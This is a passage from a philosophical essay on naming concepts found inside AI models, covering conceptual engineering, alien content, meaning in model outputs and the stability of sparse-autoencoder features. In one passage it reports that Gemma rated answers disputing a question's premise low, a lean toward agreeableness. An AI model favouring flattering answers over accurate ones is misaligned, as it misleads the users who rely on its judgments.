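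Sawyer's solution is to separate a word's meaning from the concept it expresses. Social practice determines the meaning, and the meaning determines which things the word applies to. Both can change as the practice changes. The concept ties the word to a property in the world, and the whole community may have misdescribed that property. Sawyer borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a man fully understands the accepted definition of "sofa" but suspects that everyone is wrong about what sofas are. She argues that he can have this doubt only because his thought is about sofas and not about the definition.

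Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, answers that a topic can continue without any constant element. A tree or a society lasts through change because its stages are causally connected, and he thinks topics last in the same way. Sawyer discusses a proposal to redefine "Latino" as a social category on the grounds that biological races do not exist. If they don't, the old definition applied to no one, while the new one applies to many people. Cappelen suggests that the topic continues because speakers would point to roughly the same people as examples before and after. A definition that covered only blue-eyed Finns would change the topic. He adds that the answer can depend on who is asking. In a medical discussion of failed attempts to track a biological category, even the social definition could count as changing the topic.

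The two accounts can give different results for the sentiment neuron. On Cappelen's account, "sentiment" might keep its topic when a company sorts reviews, since the clear cases of praise and complaint are much the same for the unit and for people, but it might lose its topic when a researcher asks how the unit differs from a human reader. On Sawyer's account, a large overlap would not be enough. If the unit tracks another property that merely tends to accompany sentiment, the word has a different topic, even if every user is satisfied with it. Her account explains how a whole field could be wrong about what a unit represents, but it is hard to apply here because it is less clear for sentiment than for atoms that there is a property independent of how people classify things. Cappelen's account is easier to use, but it makes the answer depend partly on the purpose of the conversation.

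A new word avoids most of this dispute, because "brell" had no earlier meaning. But the objection returns when someone uses a claim about brell to answer a question about sentiment. A customer who learns that brell is high still doesn't know whether the review is favourable. To answer that, the developer needs evidence for a further claim, for instance that reviews with high brell are nearly always favourable. The missing step is easier to notice with a new word than with a redefined "sentiment". This fits Chalmers's view that new concepts in philosophy usually matter through the claims they let people state. "Supervenience" became interesting because of claims such as that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, requires it.

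### Old associations after a new definition

A writer who carefully defines a special sense for an existing word may still be unable to reason with it. Fischer's *Conceptual control* (2020) collects psychological evidence for this. It starts from stereotypes, the features that first come to mind when people hear a word, such as *red* for "tomato". Single words activate these features within about a quarter of a second. People then infer that the thing being discussed has those features, and usually drop the inference quickly if the context contradicts it.

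Fischer argues that they fail to drop it completely when three conditions hold together:

1. One sense of the word is much more prominent than the others.
2. People interpret the rarer sense by taking the stereotype of the prominent one and suppressing whatever does not fit.
3. Some of the stereotype's core features fit, but others do not.

Features that usually occur together activate one another, so when people need to keep only some of them, the unwanted ones stay partly active and still influence judgment. Fischer calls this the salience bias.

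The main experiments use the verb "see", which can mean "know", as in "I see your point". In Fischer and Engelhardt's *Lingering stereotypes* (2020), 38 undergraduates listened to sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind", and rated their plausibility from 1 to 5. Neither sentence describes literal seeing. In a preliminary study, students firmly rejected the inference that what someone "sees" in this sense is in front of them, rating it 1.58 out of 5 on average. Even so, the listeners' pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened after the sentences about things left behind. Listeners also found these sentences less plausible than those about things ahead. When "is aware of" replaced "sees", listeners gave the two kinds of sentence almost identical ratings.

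People know their past problems better than their future ones, so listeners who took the sentences purely figuratively should have shown the opposite preference. Another group of participants did show that opposite preference when they rated plain paraphrases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prominent sense of a word can interfere with another sense even when people know the inference is wrong. But "see" meaning "know" is an established use, so the result is only indirect evidence about words that someone has just given a new sense.

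A philosophical use of "zombie" provides a more direct test. Chalmers uses the word for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no conscious experience. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) asked people to imagine that scientists copy a person molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half of the participants read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate". Of 638 eligible people, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks, and excluding the rest did not affect the key findings.

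Participants who read "duplicate" were more willing to say that the copy was conscious, by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.50). Fischer and Sytsma then looked at the 188 people who clearly accepted that the copy had the same kind of brain and behaviour as the original. The percentages below show how many of them rejected each statement about the copy.

| Statement | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
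| It could have conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |

In comments on the study, Chalmers (2022) called the result unsurprising because readers of the "zombie" version are reminded that consciousness is absent each time the word appears, while the "duplicate" version mentions this only once and briefly. Frankish (2022) suggested that "duplicate" may not be neutral either, since it may lead people to imagine a copy with everything that normally goes with a human body.

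Chalmers's objection is reasonable, since a lack of consciousness is part of what "zombie" means in philosophy. A reader who denies that the zombie is conscious may just have understood the word. Attributing features that the story rules out, such as a rotting body or a lifeless face, is better evidence of unwanted associations. Participants who had read "zombie" accepted statements about typical zombie features slightly more readily. The study therefore supports some influence from film zombies, but much less than the percentages in the table might suggest.

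### Would a subscript help?

Fischer thinks that explicitly marking a special sense will not prevent the bias. A phrase such as "in a special sense" can strengthen a competing stereotype if the word has one, but here there is only one stereotype, and people need to suppress parts of it. He illustrates this with the philosopher A. J. Ayer's argument about Macbeth's imaginary dagger. Ayer distinguishes a sense of "see" in which Macbeth did see a dagger, meaning only that his experience was like that of seeing one. Since no real dagger was there, Ayer concludes that Macbeth must have seen something else, a "sense-datum" accessible only to him. But in Ayer's special sense, Macbeth can see a dagger without there being anything that he sees. On Fischer's reading, Ayer slipped back into reasoning with the ordinary sense even though he had just set it aside.

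The zombie study also hints at this, because its story put the word in quotation marks at first use and the effect still occurred. But Fischer and Sytsma did not test a version without the quotation marks, so the marks may have weakened the effect without removing it. None of these studies tested a subscript.

*Sentiment*_M seems to meet at least two of Fischer's three conditions. To understand it, readers have to keep the contrast between positive and negative but drop the idea that someone has a feeling or opinion. It is less clear whether one sense of "sentiment" dominates. One may dominate for the general public, but researchers who classify texts are used to a thinner, technical sense. The subscript could therefore work well in a research paper but fail in a newspaper, even when it is included.

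Fischer says that when reusing a word, it is safer to pick one whose stereotype contains too little and add information than to pick one that contains too much and remove information. If that is impossible, he advises avoiding words with a single dominant sense, or at least words whose unwanted features normally accompany the wanted ones. By this test, "polarity" might be better than "sentiment", since it suggests two opposite ends and little about feelings. "Hallucination" was a risky word for AI researchers to borrow by the same test.

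Old associations can also become less harmful as a new use spreads. "Homophobic" still prompts people to think of a mental health condition, as "claustrophobic" does, but early results reported by Fischer suggest that this no longer affects their further judgments. Activists have made the social sense of "-phobic" more common than the medical one. A term for a single unit in a network is unlikely to become that common.

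### Repairing a concept or adapting to a new case

Someone could propose another word without first finding a fault in "sentiment", on the view that Hopster and Löhr (2023) defend in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*. Most accounts describe conceptual engineering as *amelioration*, the improvement of deficient concepts. When technology changes, they argue, the aim is often *adaptation*, which means keeping a set of concepts working in circumstances nobody designed it for.

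Their main example is brain death. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, even with no significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to regard these patients as alive or dead, so they were unsure whether surgeons could use the organs for transplants, or whether switching off the ventilator would be killing. The concept of brain death, together with new ethical codes, settled what to do. Hopster and Löhr point out that the new concept filled what they call a conceptual gap rather than improving the concept of death, and that nobody had needed it before ventilators existed. Technology can also produce an overlap, in which two existing concepts seem to apply at once. For instance, an AI system may seem to be both an agent and an object, which have different legal and moral consequences.

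Hopster and Löhr accept that filling a gap is an improvement, but only relative to the disruption that technology caused. Filling a gap and improving a concept therefore differ in aim and starting point, and a single project can do both. The distinction still affects what someone who proposes a word for a model concept has to show. They need not argue that "sentiment" is defective for describing people, only that it works badly for the new case and that finding a better term matters.

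Brain death easily meets that standard, since doctors had to decide how to treat actual patients. The need is weaker for the sentiment neuron, because researchers can manage for a while with the unit's number and a description. The need would grow if, say, a company began to reject job applications because of the unit's output and had to explain its decisions.

The example also shows that filling a gap doesn't require an entirely new word. "Brain death" joins two old words, and it keeps "death" because the consequences of death are meant to follow. *Sentiment*_M also adds to an old word, but for the opposite purpose, since the subscript is there to stop readers from carrying over what they know about sentiment. A word that does not contain "sentiment" has an obvious advantage for this.

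### What a fresh word costs

The most immediate drawback of a new word is that it is harder to understand. A reader who meets *sentiment*_M without a definition can at least guess the general area, while "brell" gives no clue. A report with ten such words would be unreadable for anyone who had not memorised them. Hewitt and colleagues, borrowing the idea of proximity from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, say that a new word should refer to something just beyond what its users already understand. But a term that people who study a network grasp easily may be much too hard for those who have to live with its decisions.

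A new word can also make an ordinary error look like the discovery of a strange concept. Suppose the sentiment neuron gives a high value to a sarcastic review that calls a dreadful film "a triumph". The neuron may have misjudged the sentiment, or it may be accurately detecting something else. The name "sentiment" makes the first explanation seem more likely, and a coined name such as "brell" makes the second seem more likely, before anyone has tested either. Coining a word may therefore replace one bias with another, since researchers who are eager to find human ideas in a network may be just as eager to find alien ones.

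Cases where the unit and human readers disagree are the best guide to which word to use. If the disagreements follow no pattern, the unit is an unreliable detector of sentiment, and the accurate label is the old word, "sentiment", with an error rate. If a simple rule predicts them, for example that the unit counts words of praise and ignores irony, then "amount of praise" describes the concept and no new word is needed. The case for a new word is strongest when people can learn from examples to predict new disagreements but can't state the rule they are following.

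## What would make a new word mean what the model represents?

Suppose people who study enough examples can predict how a model will sort new ones, but nobody can state the rule. This is a good case for a new word, so a researcher coins one for whatever the model is sorting by. Coining the word this way does not guarantee that it has that meaning. It might mean something else that she and her readers picked up from the examples, or just "what the model sorts by", or nothing at all. A theory of metasemantics should determine what, if anything, the word means, but philosophers developed these theories for people who learn words from one another.

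### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where average lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and social media posts, and identifies one crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might fit none of the categories people have. Cappelen and Dever call content of the second kind alien. A system with alien content could still print ordinary English, because it could be using our words for its own categories.

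We could not translate such a system's outputs, because a translation must have the same content as the original. Cappelen and Dever describe two alternatives. *Bridging* means finding a content of our own that corresponds well enough to the alien content. *Integration* means acquiring the alien content so that we can use it ourselves.

People already communicate despite differences in content. Two friends can talk about a third even if they think of him slightly differently. A description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows. Sometimes the two contents are of different kinds but serve similar purposes. On one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so it is neither true nor false. A listener who takes it as the statement "I am in pain" has changed the content but can still respond sensibly.

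For example, Hewitt and colleagues trained the word *good*_M on Gemma's ratings of its own answers. Someone could explain this word as "agreeable", since Gemma gave low marks to refusals and to answers that disputed a question's premise. That would help a user who wonders why a correct answer scored badly. But it would mislead her wherever Gemma's ratings and agreeableness differ, and she couldn't tell from the word "agreeable" where that happens.

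### "Gloobish"

Integration takes more than introducing a word and stipulating that it applies to whatever an AI system detects. Cappelen and Dever point out that this stipulation can give the word either of two meanings. Their example is "gloobish", for the feature that a system picks out when its red light flashes.

Under *semantic deference*, the AI system is part of the meaning of "gloobish", which means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Under *metasemantic deference*, the system only explains how the word got its meaning. If the system picks out a property *P*, "gloobish" means *P*. Similarly, "Ada" refers to a particular girl because her parents gave her that name, but it does not mean "the girl whose parents named her Ada".

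The two versions of "gloobish" have the same extension in the actual world but different intensions. If *I(w)* is the word's extension in a possible situation *w*, then on the most natural reading:

- Semantic deference: *I(w)* = everything in *w* that has whatever feature the system picks out in *w*
- Metasemantic deference: *I(w)* = everything in *w* that has *P*

If the developers had used different training data and the light had flashed for left-handed people, left-handed people would be gloobish under semantic deference but not under metasemantic deference. Under metasemantic deference, the light would be detecting something else.

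Semantic deference is as easy as any other stipulation, and Cappelen and Dever think it is too easy to be useful for most purposes. They define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can now use "iliadic" in sentences, but has learned nothing about Achilles or his anger, and could have done as much by quoting the Greek.

Metasemantic deference would make the alien content part of our language, but it is unclear how we could achieve such deference. Deferring to someone may partly consist of respecting them and thinking they know more about the subject, and it may not make sense to take either attitude toward an AI system. Even if we can defer to a machine, deference might transfer meanings only between people. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we would first have to know what gives the machine's outputs their content.

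Under semantic deference, "this answer is *good*_M" means roughly that Gemma would rate the answer highly, which anyone can check by running Gemma. But apart from random variation between runs, Gemma's ratings could never be wrong about which answers are *good*_M, and if further training led Gemma to rate refusals highly, refusals would become *good*_M. Under metasemantic deference, the word would name the property that Gemma's ratings track, so a rating could be wrong, just as a thermometer reading can be. This requires such a property to exist, and there may be none if the ratings come from several unrelated tendencies, such as rating refusals low and vague replies high.

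The existing experiment supports only the reading on which *good*_M means "what Gemma rates highly", because Hewitt and colleagues selected the training examples by rating and did not establish what the ratings track. That reading is still more useful than "iliadic" suggests. Someone who uses the word this way can collect more ratings, look for patterns and perhaps discover a property behind them, just as doctors can talk about "whatever is causing these symptoms" while they look for the cause.

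### Naming by pointing at examples

Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn an alien category from examples. Children learn many words this way, but any set of examples fits more than one category. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. As Eklund explains in *AI and Alien Languages*, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*.

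Suppose "grue" describes anything that is green and observed before 2040, or blue and not observed before then. In 2026, a jeweller teaches an apprentice the word "green" by showing him a thousand emeralds, all of which are both green and grue. If the apprentice takes the word to mean "grue", he and the jeweller will agree about every stone they look at before 2040. But when a miner digs up a new emerald and a new sapphire in 2041, the jeweller will call the emerald "green" and the apprentice will call the sapphire "green". Showing him another million emeralds before 2040 would not have exposed the misunderstanding.

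The same problem arises without dates. Suppose someone coins a word to apply to some of 110 answers and has labelled 100 of the 110. The word may or may not apply to each of the other ten, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different extensions agree with all her labels. Each new label halves that number, but a model can produce an unlimited number of different answers, so she can never label them all.

People rarely notice this because they tend to find the same things similar. Anyone shown a row of emeralds thinks of green rather than grue. A model may not share this sense of similarity. Eklund considers it fairly obvious that a language could have words for categories so grue-like that we would struggle to understand them. If a model concept is like that, researchers could study the same examples, agree on what the concept is, and all be wrong.

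A milder version of the problem has come up in neologism learning, where many of the training examples for the word "likely" were also short. The researchers checked whether the word just meant "short" by combining it with another word. Such tests can rule out only the rival meanings that someone has thought of.

Someone who names a model concept can write new cases where two candidate meanings differ and test the model on them today, whereas the jeweller has to wait until 2040. But a finite number of answers can't prove that only one meaning is left.

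In practice, people can learn a great deal from examples. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, so its concepts did not come from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught some of those concepts to four grandmasters, using positions chosen as prototypes of each concept. All four players got better at solving these positions.

This is the best evidence that a concept can pass from a machine to people without being named. But it comes from only four people, all among the strongest players in the world, so it doesn't show much about what an ordinary player could learn. A grandmaster whose solutions improved may also have learned a concept that differs from AlphaZero's but leads to the same moves in these positions. That hardly matters in chess, where the moves are equally good either way. It would matter if the players introduced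 a word for the concept and used it to say what AlphaZero was thinking. Still, they could recognise new cases of what the word described, which users of "iliadic" can't do.

### Causal chains

In Kripke's account of names, which explained how "Ada" came to refer to a girl, each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person she heard it from. She doesn't need to understand much about that thing, which makes the account attractive for concepts that nobody can describe.

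A researcher could use this method to name a pattern inside a model. She can inspect the model and announce that "brell" is the activity of a certain unit, and she and others only need to be able to identify that activity again. Using "brell" to name the property in the world that the unit detects is more complicated, because the causal chain has to run from that property through the training data to the unit, and then to her.

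Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the difficulty with Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the program's causal history. SmartCredit got its weights by learning to match the scores human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants. The answer can't come from the program's design, because the same initial network could have learned from other data to predict people's politics or favourite films.

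But this history leads back to the assessors' opinions at least as directly as to whether the applicants repaid their loans. If the assessors were biased against some group, we could describe SmartCredit as measuring creditworthiness badly or as measuring the assessors' opinions well. The same difficulty arises for *good*_M, because many things influenced Gemma's ratings and a causal theory must specify which of them the word is about.

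### Conventions

David Lewis explained meaning by convention instead. In Eklund's summary, a population uses a language when its members have a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in it, which means they try to say only what is true in that language and tend to believe what others say in it. Cappelen and Dever doubt that AI systems can take part in such a convention. If alien content depends on such a convention, integration may be hard or even impossible.

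The model does not need to take part, however, if people want the word only for talking to one another. Researchers who study the same network could have a convention about "brell" among themselves, as ornithologists do about bird names. They would have to agree on most cases, so the concept would have to be one that people can learn. But their practice, not the model, would then determine what the word means. If they all began to apply "brell" to slightly different cases from those that activate the unit, they would be changing the word's meaning, not making a mistake, unless they regularly checked the unit and corrected themselves.

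### Eklund's three grades of alienness

All these methods assume that the new word will belong to a familiar grammatical kind, such as adjective or noun. Eklund asks whether a language could be alien in a deeper way. He finds three kinds of case in Cappelen and Dever's discussion:

1. The language has strange predicates. A predicate is an expression such as "is green" that says something about a thing, and "is grue" is a predicate too, however odd the category.
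2. The sentences are true or false, but consist of expressions that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else we have.
3. The language has nothing that is true or false, although it still describes the world in some way. Its expressions might, for instance, place constraints on probabilities.

Eklund does not count languages of the first kind as alien, since they differ from ours only in which categories they have words for. Eklund's handout *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024) uses a different classification. In it, a language is alien if it has structural resources that familiar languages lack, and *thoroughly* alien if it builds its sentences entirely from unfamiliar kinds of expression. A third group represents things without sentences, perhaps as maps and pictures do.

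Convincing examples of alien languages are hard to find. One proposal is a language in which every expression is of the same type, so that "Socrates Plato" could be a sentence. Eklund replies that we could easily adopt a convention on which this sentence says that Socrates stands in some relation to Plato, so the sentence would only look strange. He calls this the disguise objection. If someone explains an alien sentence in English, it seems to be an English thought in disguise, and if she can't explain it, we may doubt it means anything. Eklund still believes alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds none of the arguments against them convincing.

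Eklund gives a tentative reason to connect them with AI. Some linguists hold that people learn language through an inborn faculty specific to language, while deep learning uses general methods that work on any data. If these linguists are right, a model's English sentences might have a different underlying structure from ours. Eklund stresses that this is speculative, since a general learner may well acquire the structure that English has. He finds it more plausible that a language AI systems developed for themselves would have a structure of its own.

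The words researchers have trained so far belong at most to the first grade. *Good*_M and "likely" work roughly like adjectives in requests, and *good*_M can also be combined with "not". Anyone coining such a word has to worry about grue-like categories, but present evidence gives no reason to worry about an alien grammar.

### Adding a word for whatever the aliens represent

If a language is alien in Eklund's sense, we might still try to borrow from it. For example, we might hear an angel say "flurg" and announce that our new word *F* refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund rejects this as a way to overcome the limits of our language. He grants that *F* might refer to the same thing as "flurg", but holds that it would not represent that thing in the same way.

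In a reply, *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Kevin Richardson (2026) calls the borrowing strategy "piggybacking" and agrees that the simple version fails. On Eklund's view, the sentence should also show the structure of what it represents. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" plausibly describe the same fact, but the second suggests that numbers exist. Similarly, a single letter could stand for the fact that Socrates is wise, but the sentence "Socrates is wise" shows more clearly that the fact involves an object and a property.

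Richardson tries to repair the strategy by piggybacking on the structure as well. A letter can represent an object and a property if we decide that its crossbar stands for Socrates and the rest for wisdom. The mapping *h* from one system to another must preserve how the parts combine, so that *h(a ∗ b)* = *h(a)* ∘ *h(b)*, where ∗ joins parts in the first system and ∘ joins them in the second. So we could stipulate that *F* refers to what "flurg" refers to and has a logical form that preserves whatever makes "flurg" a good picture of reality.

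Richardson admits that such a stipulation is ambitious and may be impossible in practice, and claims only that nothing rules it out in principle. That is enough to counter Eklund's definition, which says that our languages cannot present alien structure at all, but it helps much less with coining a word. Declaring that *F* has whatever structure "flurg" has, without knowing that structure, is uncomfortably like declaring that "iliadic" means whatever the Greek means.

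Richardson's positive proposal is more useful here. He thinks aliens would differ from us in how they understand their language, not in what it can represent. We understand a sentence *indirectly* when we know, believe or perceive that it means such and such, and *directly* when we entertain or believe what it says upon hearing it. We could understand an alien language indirectly, but direct understanding might take mental abilities we lack. Similarly, a word for a model's concept could refer to the right thing even if nobody who uses the word can think about that thing as the model does. The four grandmasters seem to have gained some direct understanding, while a person who knows only that *good*_M stands for what Gemma rates highly has none.

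### Do a model's outputs mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words a language model produces don't mean anything. In their view, words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models cannot have these intentions.

In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and her listeners take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention, and not the most obvious interpretation, settled what "bat" meant. They generalise from such cases, arguing that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong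 to any number of possible languages, so the speaker's attitudes must connect them to one. These attitudes can be implicit, so even a child who could not explain them has them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for the second premise on how models work. Models break text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, are trained only to predict tokens, and choose each token partly at random. The same architecture can learn from brain scans or protein data, and they say it has no way to determine whether its input is language. On their view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call the result *ersatz meaning* and compare it to the meaning people might read into an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence.

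One of these technical arguments is weak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the input embedding, but a transformer then adjusts each word's representation to fit the surrounding words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes this step as the reason transformers improved on older systems that gave "bank" one vector for both rivers and money. A model may still lack intentions, but its representation of "bat" depends on which kind of bat the text is about.

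Cappelen and Dever would question the first premise instead. They argue that human language depends on intentions or causal chains because of contingent facts about people, so a machine's outputs could have meaning for other reasons. They accept that this must not make meaning too easy to find. Suppose Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says. Alex would have to explain why the crystals should count. Cappelen and Dever think such an explanation has to start from what contents are for, such as assessing how well someone acts or reasons. A system that guides an economy might have contents, since we can assess how well it guides the economy, but the rock does not.

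### Names a model inherits and names it invents

Another reply to the sceptics is that a model can inherit the meanings of human words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Mandelkern and Linzen defend this view with the case of Lucy, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a website's false claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she still refers to Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A model also gets its words from text with a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that inheritance itself requires an intention. Kripke remarked that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not inherited its reference.

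Grindrod starts from Gareth Evans's idea of a *naming practice*, a public body of information about the thing a name refers to. *Producers* deal with that thing directly and can add information about it, while *consumers* only use the information that others have gathered, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They have absorbed much of what people say about Aristotle, and they can rephrase it, expand on it and answer questions about it. Evans required users of a name to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that the later conversation could settle which of two meanings a word had.

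Grindrod finds further support in Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains a word's meaning by the function that has led people to keep reproducing it. The ant's trail is a coincidence, but a model produces a word partly because of the function the word has served in communication between people. This seems a reasonable account of how a model uses "Aristotle" or "bat", but it does not help with a new word for a model concept, because there is no established practice for the model to join. If models are only consumers of such practices, people have to start the new one.

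Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe cases in which models appear to do more than pass on meaning. They begin with the view that a model is a cultural technology like a photocopier, which passes on meaning but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They show that this view can account for new sentences. A program that randomly swaps names might turn a true sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false and may be new, but it has a meaning because its words and form come from meaningful text.

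New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, played a critical role in the Revolution and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though no text in the training data uses it for him. In their second case, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

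If these names refer and models have no intentions, some person's intentions must be responsible. Lederman and Mahowald examine four candidates:

- The people whose feedback shaped the model. But models without such training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- The model's creators. But two teams could build the same model, one for chatting and one only for measuring the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first produced meaningful text.
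- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could happen to produce the same prompt, and the invented name would still seem to refer.
- The reader. They consider this the best option, but it makes meaning too easy to find. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, yet the frogs would not be using an English word.

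They propose a simpler explanation for anyone who accepts *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation is accurate, covers many situations and is easy to apply. For example, a friend's trip to the café is easier to predict from a wish for coffee than from atomic physics. If a language model's behaviour is also well explained by supposing that it has intentions, then it has them, and it can introduce a name as a person would. Interpretationism does not require the model to be conscious or intelligent, but many philosophers reject the view.

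In reply to the photocopier comparison, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models respond to the statistics of text and not to its meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. They say a model trained on that community's text would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on ours. This is true only if both sets of text have exactly the same statistics. If "snow" meant coal and every other word kept its meaning, people would seldom write that snow is white. Keeping the statistics the same would require changing the other meanings, or the world, to match. The example, like grue, shows that text alone does not determine meaning, but it does not show that real text contains no information about what its words are about.

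The invented names are good evidence that a model can use a new label consistently and describe what it names well enough for a reader to identify it. They are weaker evidence about model concepts, because people could have picked out the things named without the new labels. The description of "Marion Starlight" pointed to somebody people already knew, and anyone can look at a part of a picture.

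If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, Gemma means nothing by its words. People could still coin a word for a model concept, because a thing can have a name without meaning anything, as layers of rock and diseases do. A pattern that guides what a model does can have a name too, provided that it is a single pattern and people can find it again. But the people who coin the word could not say that *good*_M means what Gemma means by it. When Gemma offers "lack" as a synonym for a word it has learned, they would have to treat this as a clue about its behaviour, not as testimony.

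## Is there anything stable inside a model for a word to name?

People can use a name only if they can tell when they have met the same thing again. "Brell", the invented word for whatever the sentiment neuron detects, could name three different things, each with its own test for what counts as the same thing.

| What "brell" names | What counts as the same concept again |
|---|---|
| A feature of one network, here the unit itself | The same unit in the same network. In a retrained network, researchers would have to find a part that responds to the same texts and affects the output in the same way. |
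| A pattern of behaviour, here the way the network sorts reviews | Any system that sorts reviews in the same way, including reviews nobody used to define the word. Its internal workings don't matter. |
| A property in the world that the network tracks, perhaps the amount of praise in a review | Any review that has the property, whether or not a network detects it. |

Networks can behave the same way but differ in their internal units or in what they track. If a developer retrains a network from scratch, the new one may sort reviews exactly as before without having any single unit that does the sorting. Two networks may sort a thousand reviews identically even though one tracks praise and the other tracks approval, because none of the reviews is sarcastic.

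### Do features recur when researchers look again?

A unit in a frozen network is easy to find again, since it has a number. But many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for *directions* instead, which are weighted combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it. In symbols,

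*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *x* is the activation, *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any given text.

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random numbers. If it uncovers features that the model has, a different random start should lead to the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random start. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it back into the sum. For each kind of vector, an algorithm paired the features of the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They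 counted a feature as shared if both vectors led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

Only 42% of the features passed. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% passed, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had coined a term for the citation feature would not have found that feature in the other run's dictionary.

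A study with more runs found somewhat more stability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in 5% or fewer. Their test was easier to pass because they matched only the vectors that add features back, and they also used a different model. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

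Stability also depends on the method. With an older type of autoencoder, 81% of the features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. The features that are easiest to find again are probably also the ones that English can already describe, which is a problem for anyone who wants to coin words.

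A feature can have a convincing description without being stable. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few features recurred at the usual threshold, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Researchers should therefore check that a feature recurs in a second run before naming it.

### Different ways to divide the same space

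The instability could come from the autoencoder rather than the model, which stayed the same throughout these experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, though individually hard to find again, lay in much the same region of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same floor using different axes, one measuring positions along north and east and the other along north-east and north-west.

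To test this explanation, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The experiment shows that this kind of ambiguity can produce unstable features, but it doesn't show that all unstable features in real models arise this way. When they do, a word could name the whole region, but a word for one direction within it would name an axis that happened to come out of one run.

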